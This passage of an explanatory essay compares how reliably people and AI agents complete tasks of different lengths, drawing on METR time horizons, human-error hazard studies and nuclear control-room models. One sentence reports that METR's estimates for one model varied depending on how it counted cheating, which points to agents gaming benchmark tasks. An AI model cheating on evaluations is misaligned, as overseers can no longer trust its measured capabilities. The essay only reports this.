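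Some people made their first mistake within seconds, while others lasted more than 25 minutes. Askren and Regulinski rejected a constant error rate. Weibull, gamma and log-normal curves all fitted the times acceptably. For the two kinds of error combined, the Weibull shape was about 0.7. The next table compares their fitted curve with a constant error rate that also gives a 50% chance of a first mistake by about 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

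| Time on the task | No error yet, Weibull (shape 0.7) | No error yet, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70% | 77% |
| 5 minutes | 34% | 27% |
| 10 minutes | 17% | 7% |
| 30 minutes | 2% | 0.04% |

On the Weibull curve, the risk of a first error at ten minutes is half the risk at one minute. Unlike METR's human curve, this one tracks elapsed time on a single task, so differences between tasks don't affect it.

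Differences between people could still explain a fall in the overall risk, as they could among the released prisoners. Each of the 51 people contributed one measured time to each analysis, and the inattentive ones probably made their mistakes early. People may also have improved with practice, since two minutes is not long. Sinha and colleagues assume that people usually get better at a task by doing it, while language models become less accurate, but they did not test any people.

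A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations by having the same people repeat the session many times, just as agents repeat METR's tasks. The lights fail at random, so nobody could memorise the solution. If each person's own times still showed a falling risk, differences between people could not be the cause. Researchers could also record what happens after an error. Askren and Regulinski analysed only first errors, which they found easiest to simulate in a laboratory, so their results can't show whether one mistake makes another more likely.

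Watching lights is also very different from programming. Each flash takes a second and is unrelated to the one before, while a programmer may spend an hour building on a decision that turns out to be wrong. The experiment shows that the hazard of a person's first error need not be constant even when the work never changes, but the value of 0.7 does not obviously apply to software tasks.

### Control rooms: more time means more success

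Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants use the Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model, among other tools, to estimate how likely a crew is to respond to an emergency in time. Representatives of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American organisation funded by power companies, told a committee of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, that EPRI developed the model in 1984.

HCR uses Weibull curves to model the chance that a crew has not yet responded, with time measured relative to the crew's typical response time. Analysts adjust the typical time for the operators' experience, their stress and the quality of the control panel. EPRI then timed crews in its operator reliability experiments, and the later version, HCR/ORE, describes response times with a log-normal curve.

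These curves slope the opposite way from METR's. The event on the time axis is a success, the correct response, so the chance of success rises as time passes. With a log-normal curve, it is:

chance of responding in time = Φ(ln(available / typical) / σ)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and σ is the spread of the log response times. The table uses an invented σ of 0.5.

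| Typical time needed | 10 minutes available | 20 minutes available | 40 minutes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 92% | 99.7% |
| 20 minutes | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| 40 minutes | 0.3% | 8% | 50% |

Each row is a control-room curve, in which the job stays the same and the crew gets more time. Each column is a task-length curve, in which the time limit stays the same and the job gets longer. The model includes no irreparable mistakes, so success rates in each column fall only because more crews run out of time. METR's eight-hour limit on pay works in the same way, so control-room models are a reasonable guide to how a time limit affects success.

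Crew response times are a poor guide to whether the risk of error rises or falls during work. A log-normal curve implies that the chance of a crew responding in the next minute, if it has not yet responded, rises at first and then falls. The fall could mean that crews get stuck on a wrong diagnosis, but it could equally mean that the quick crews have already responded and only the slow ones are left.

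The evidence behind the curves is also limited. The NRC later reported on an international study that compared the predictions of several reliability methods with the performance of 14 real crews, who each handled four accidents in a simulator at Halden, Norway. If crews fail at a task one time in 20, there is a 49% chance that all 14 will succeed, so a study of this size can measure typical response times much better than rare failures. According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024), estimates based on response time also depend on the type of accident and the type of crew.

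The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) warns against relying only on a simple curve of reliability against time to find out why people fail, because such a curve uses time as a stand-in for the cause of every error. The same warning applies to METR's curves, which don't distinguish failures by cause.

Control room operators follow written procedures, work as a crew and respond to alarms, usually within minutes. METR's contractors worked alone for hours without a procedure. They could also usually stop and think without the problem getting worse, whereas a reactor leak can get worse while operators decide what to do.

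### Mistakes in longer and more varied work

The evidence closest to programming comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which introduces Traverse, a collection of agent runs of 20 to 200 steps from several kinds of work. The mistakes in these runs arose naturally, and people marked the first one. Agents working on software often did not notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and other feedback exposed them. Agents operating ordinary computer programs noticed that something was wrong but had too little feedback to fix it.

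The running-sum experiment gives no such feedback, so the model never learns that its total is wrong. A risk that rises in that experiment could therefore stay constant, or even fall, in software work with good tests. Differences in feedback may also help explain why METR finds much shorter time horizons for visual computer work than for software.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) brings together several such records. In repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use many software tools, a tool call that departed from the expected path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. The comparison controls for the model and the task, so differences in task difficulty alone don't explain the increase. In the 2,518 runs that make up Traverse, agents seldom spotted what they had got wrong, and many never got back on track after the first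 mistake. The Traverse evidence is observational, and harder tasks may produce both more first mistakes and fewer recoveries.

Differences between tasks also affect attempts to predict failure while an agent is still working. Prediction programs seem to perform well when researchers pool runs from many tasks, but almost all the comparisons behind their scores are between runs of different tasks. Early in a run, the programs can barely predict which of two attempts at the same task will fail.

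*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also includes a simple model of recovery. At each step, an agent whose work has no errors makes one with probability q, while an agent whose work contains an error repairs it with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. Suppose q is 2% and b is 5%, and all three probabilities stay constant throughout the run.

| Chance of repairing an error at each step (r) | Long-run risk of failure per step | Half-life |
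|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 34 steps |
| 10% | 0.6% | 113 steps |
| 30% | 0.3% | 254 steps |

The half-lives apply once the risk of failure has levelled off. At the start, the agent can't fail, because it has not yet made an error that could become fatal. The risk then rises as more of the surviving runs contain an unrepaired error, and with a 10% chance of repair it levels off after about 20 steps. This rise happens even though the agent never gets worse at anything. It would last longer for an agent whose mistakes take longer to become fatal.

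Nobody has published similar step-by-step records of skilled people on software tasks lasting hours. Reviewers could mark the first mistake in each of METR's recordings of its contractors and note whether the contractor repaired it. Comparing the share of mistakes repaired by people and by agents on the same tasks would directly test Ord's suggestion that people are better at correcting their own work. Differences between contractors would still affect how the risk appeared to change over time.

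## At what task length, if any, do people become more reliable than agents?

METR fitted the same kind of curve to its contractors' success rates as to each agent's. People do worse than recent agents on short tasks, but their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so beyond some length people are more reliable. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the length where the curves cross, instead of the 50% horizon, to track how close agents are to people.

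### Where the curves meet

On METR's original suite, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for people. The slope, which is the drop in the log odds of success each time task length doubles, is 0.58 for GPT-5 and about 0.38 for people. The table compares the two fitted curves.

| Human time of task | GPT-5 | METR's contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 57% |
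| 2 hours | 53% | 47% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 30% |
| 16 hours | 16% | 22% |

According to the essay, GPT-5 is more reliable than people until tasks reach 269 minutes, or about 4.5 hours, after which people are more reliable.

The evidence that people are more reliable than agents on long tasks is weak. Even at 16 hours, the success rates are 22% for people and 16% for agents. Reliably telling those rates apart would take about 670 independent attempts from each group, but the original suite has only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

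The crossing point T follows from the two horizons and the two slopes:

T = h_A · (h_A / h_H)^(b_H / (b_A − b_H))

Here h_A and h_H are the 50% horizons of the agent and of people, and b_A and b_H are their slopes. The essay rounds the human slope to 0.38 in one place and 0.39 in another, and 0.385 fits both. For GPT-5, the exponent is 0.385 / 0.195, or about 2, so the crossing is at 137 × (137/98)² ≈ 268 minutes.

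The exponent has the difference between the slopes in its denominator. When the slopes are far apart, as they are for GPT-5, errors in them have a limited effect on the crossing. Raising the human slope from 0.35 to 0.42 would move it from 3.8 hours to 5.5 hours. But as the agent's slope approaches the human one, the exponent grows without limit.

### How Claude Opus 4.5 reached 444 billion minutes

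METR's fit gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a slope of about 0.40, which is about 0.02 steeper than the human slope. With so small a difference, the exponent is over 19. Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.95 times the human one, and 2.95 raised to that power is about a billion. The next table keeps Opus 4.5's horizon fixed and changes only its slope.

| Slope assumed for Opus 4.5 | Length beyond which people are more reliable |
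|---|---|
| 0.58 (same as GPT-5) | 41 hours |
| 0.50 | 180 hours |
| 0.45 | 2,900 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work |
| 0.42 | 700,000 hours, or about 350 working years |
| 0.405 (METR's fit) | 444 billion minutes |
| 0.385 or less | No such length |

The essay warns against taking the 444 billion literally, since both curves are close to zero at such lengths. It takes the result to mean that Opus 4.5 is better than METR's contractors at every length in the suite. This more modest conclusion still depends on the same slope. With a slope of 0.58, people would overtake Opus 4.5 at 41 hours, slightly longer than METR's longest task.

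The result is just as sensitive to the human curve. If METR's contractors succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, with unchanged success on one-minute tasks, Opus 4.5's crossing would fall to 36 minutes, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would fall from 440 minutes to 39. Opus 4.5 would then cross slightly earlier than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, instead of much later.

### Do agents have different slopes?

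Opus 4.5's jump matters only if its slope really differs from those of other agents. Barry's analysis for METR casts doubt on that, because it found that a shared slope best predicts results on unseen task families. The more he pulled the agents' separate slopes towards their average, the better the predictions became.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the test with different scoring rules. They divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups at a time and predicted the fifth. A shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. The exception was a measure of how good the 50% horizons are when every task counts equally. Their own curves, which also share one slope, did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12.

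Agents could still have different slopes, because a shared slope may predict better only because METR has too few tasks to estimate 20 or more slopes accurately. But the result is enough to undermine the 444 billion figure, which depends on the second decimal place of one agent's slope.

Barry's shared-slope results put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 5.2 times its 80% horizon, which implies a slope of 0.58 for all agents, the same as GPT-5's own. With this slope, people overtake Opus 4.5 at the 41 hours shown in the table, and probably at a shorter task length, because a steeper slope usually also lowers a strong model's 50% horizon. The shared slope reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4. If Opus 4.5's fell by the same proportion, people would overtake it at around 14 hours.

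### The claimed doubling every 1.9 months

The essay finds that the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. It projects that agents will match METR's contractors on month-long tasks by December 2026 but won't reach a one-month 50% horizon until November 2030.

Most of the difference in speed follows from the formula. With slopes of 0.58 and 0.385, the crossing grows with the cube of the agent's horizon, so it grows about eightfold each time the horizon doubles. If the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the crossing doubles about every 2.3 months. Gentler slopes in newer agents may account for the rest of the difference. The 1.9-month figure fairly describes how fast agents were gaining on METR's contractors, but it isn't evidence of progress that METR's plot had missed.

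#### Would agents overtake people at every length?

The essay also argues that the crossing point follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. If agents' slopes keep getting gentler, they will eventually match the human slope, and people will no longer overtake agents at any length. The essay compares the hyperbola with steady exponential growth using Akaike weights, which divide the support between two curves after penalising the one with more parameters. The hyperbola has a weight of 0.99 for the crossing point but only 0.45 for METR's 50% horizon.

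The projected date depends on how good the human baseline is:

| Human success at 16 hours | Agents ahead at every length by |
|---|---|
| 22% (METR's contractors) | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 |

The dates are close together because a hyperbola is almost vertical near its end. The dates also depend on the agents' slopes following a trend over time, which is doubtful. Among OpenAI's models, release date explains only about 30% of the variation in slope, and extending that trend directly gives a date around 2029. The essay's author says in the comments that the trend across all companies was not statistically significant until Opus 4.5 came out. The author also acknowledges that the Akaike weights change a lot with the choice of models, and leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because METR could not test them in the usual way.

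If all agents share a slope of 0.58, there is no basis for the hyperbola. The task length at which people become more reliable than agents still grows quickly, but it remains finite.

### Current agents against METR's contractors

The exponential projection has held up better and, if anything, was too slow. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's success rate crosses the human rate at a task length of about 210 hours. The 1.9-month trend would have reached that length in about August 2026, but Anthropic released the model in February.

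Part of this lead comes from METR's change of task suite. The human curve describes the original tasks, but METR measured Opus 4.6 on the later suite. GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes on the original tasks and 214 minutes on the later ones. This moves the point where its curve crosses the same human curve from 4.5 hours to about 17 hours.

The crossing point is also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a slope of 0.58, people would become more reliable than the agent at 46 hours for the low end of that interval and at 98,000 hours (about 49 working years) for the high end. Even 46 hours is longer than the longest task in the suite, which is 30 hours. So by early 2026 an agent was probably more reliable than METR's contractors at every task length METR could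 test.

The data on later agents are less reliable. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An agent that succeeds at most of the longest tasks fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR's June estimates of that length for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating. At these lengths, the point at which people become more reliable than agents is even harder to estimate, because it also depends on the human success rate.

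Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks in METR's November update, which has longer tasks, that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the report is based on METR's usual 50% horizon, the models' 40-hour horizon is about 25 times the contractors' 98 minutes. The human curve extrapolates to 15% success at 40 hours, but METR's original study had no tasks that long. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of the update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

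#### Against better-motivated people

METR believes its payment scheme made its contractors fail too often, so it is more useful to compare agents with people who had good reason to finish. The table below compares three agents, each assigned a slope of 0.58, with four human curves. The first human curve is METR's own. The second keeps METR's slope but raises the 50% horizon to eight hours, roughly what METR expected before it saw the results. The other two are for the essay's hypothetical groups, which have the contractors' success rate on one-minute tasks but a gentler slope.

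| Human curve | GPT-5 (horizon 2.3 hours) | Opus 4.6 (8.4 hours) | An agent with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's contractors | 4.5 hours | 210 hours | 22,600 hours |
| 50% success at 8 hours | 12 minutes | 9 hours | 960 hours |
| 50% success at 16 hours | 29 minutes | 5 hours | 83 hours |
| 80% success at 16 hours | 10 minutes | 53 minutes | 6 hours |

Each entry is the task length beyond which people are more reliable than the agent. Each of the three stronger groups would overtake GPT-5 at task lengths of half an hour or less. Opus 4.6 would stay ahead of two of those groups until tasks took most of a working day. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would fall behind on tasks of a day or less only against people who complete 80% of 16-hour tasks. Nobody knows whether such people exist for METR's tasks, and better pay can't give people expertise they lack.

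The agents' lead over the stronger groups is therefore much smaller than their lead over METR's contractors, but it has grown in the same way. The crossing depends more on the human data than on the agent data. It changes by a factor of about 240 down the Opus 4.6 column, but by a factor of 5 to 50 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 in each of the bottom three rows.

Correcting the task lengths would help less. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) counted failed human attempts when estimating how long tasks take, which Barry had not done. This raised agents' horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling times by less than 10%. The human horizon would rise too, so the length at which people become more reliable than agents might move from four hours to six, but the same tasks would lie on either side of it.

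Another possible bias, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors. If it did, the human curve falls too slowly with task length, because better people attempted the longer tasks. A typical contractor would then overtake an agent at a greater length than the fitted curves suggest, if at all.

### What the curve implies about a month of work

The essay's figure of 3% for people's success on one-month tasks counts a month as 720 hours. Using a working month of about 167 hours gives 7%. Reaching the shorter month also takes about two fewer doublings of agents' time horizon, so the projected dates are earlier. At 1.9 months per doubling, agents would match METR's contractors on one-month tasks in August 2026 instead of December. At 6.8 months per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach one month in about September 2029 instead of November 2030.

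The curve comes from tasks of up to 30 hours, and longer tasks may not follow the same trend in difficulty, so neither 3% nor 7% can be taken as people's success rate on month-long work.

The extrapolated 7% success rate at one month doesn't describe METR's own conditions either, because contractors stopped being paid after eight hours. To finish a 167-hour task in that time, someone would have to work 21 times as fast as a typical successful person. By Barry's estimate of how much contractors' times vary, fewer than one person in 10,000 is that fast, so the success rate under METR's rules would be practically zero. The 7% also doesn't describe ordinary work, where people mostly take on projects they expect to finish and can ask colleagues for help or renegotiate the goal.

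### Comparisons on real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. It relies largely on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use agents. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.58 should complete about 90% of benchmark tasks that take two to four hours and 84% of those that take four to eight. In October, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of its real research tasks in the shorter range and 35% in the longer one.

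That is close to METR's human curve at the same lengths, about 42% and 33%. But the contractors attempted different tasks under different conditions, so the similarity doesn't show that agents and people are equally good at OpenAI's research. OpenAI's researchers presumably fail less often on their own work than METR's contractors do on METR's tasks. Agents are far more reliable than those contractors on benchmark tasks, but OpenAI's researchers might well be more reliable than agents on OpenAI's tasks at every length.

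People also remain ahead on some tasks for reasons other than length. In METR's November update, agents designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily use such tasks for reinforcement learning because a program can't easily check the answers.

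METR has also measured an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is the better value below that budget, and the person is above it. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

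METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each one-percent speedup, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The largest equals the cost of 22 hours of a person's work at the same rate. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, but the measure has an advantage over success rates because it includes the cost of failed attempts. The contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.
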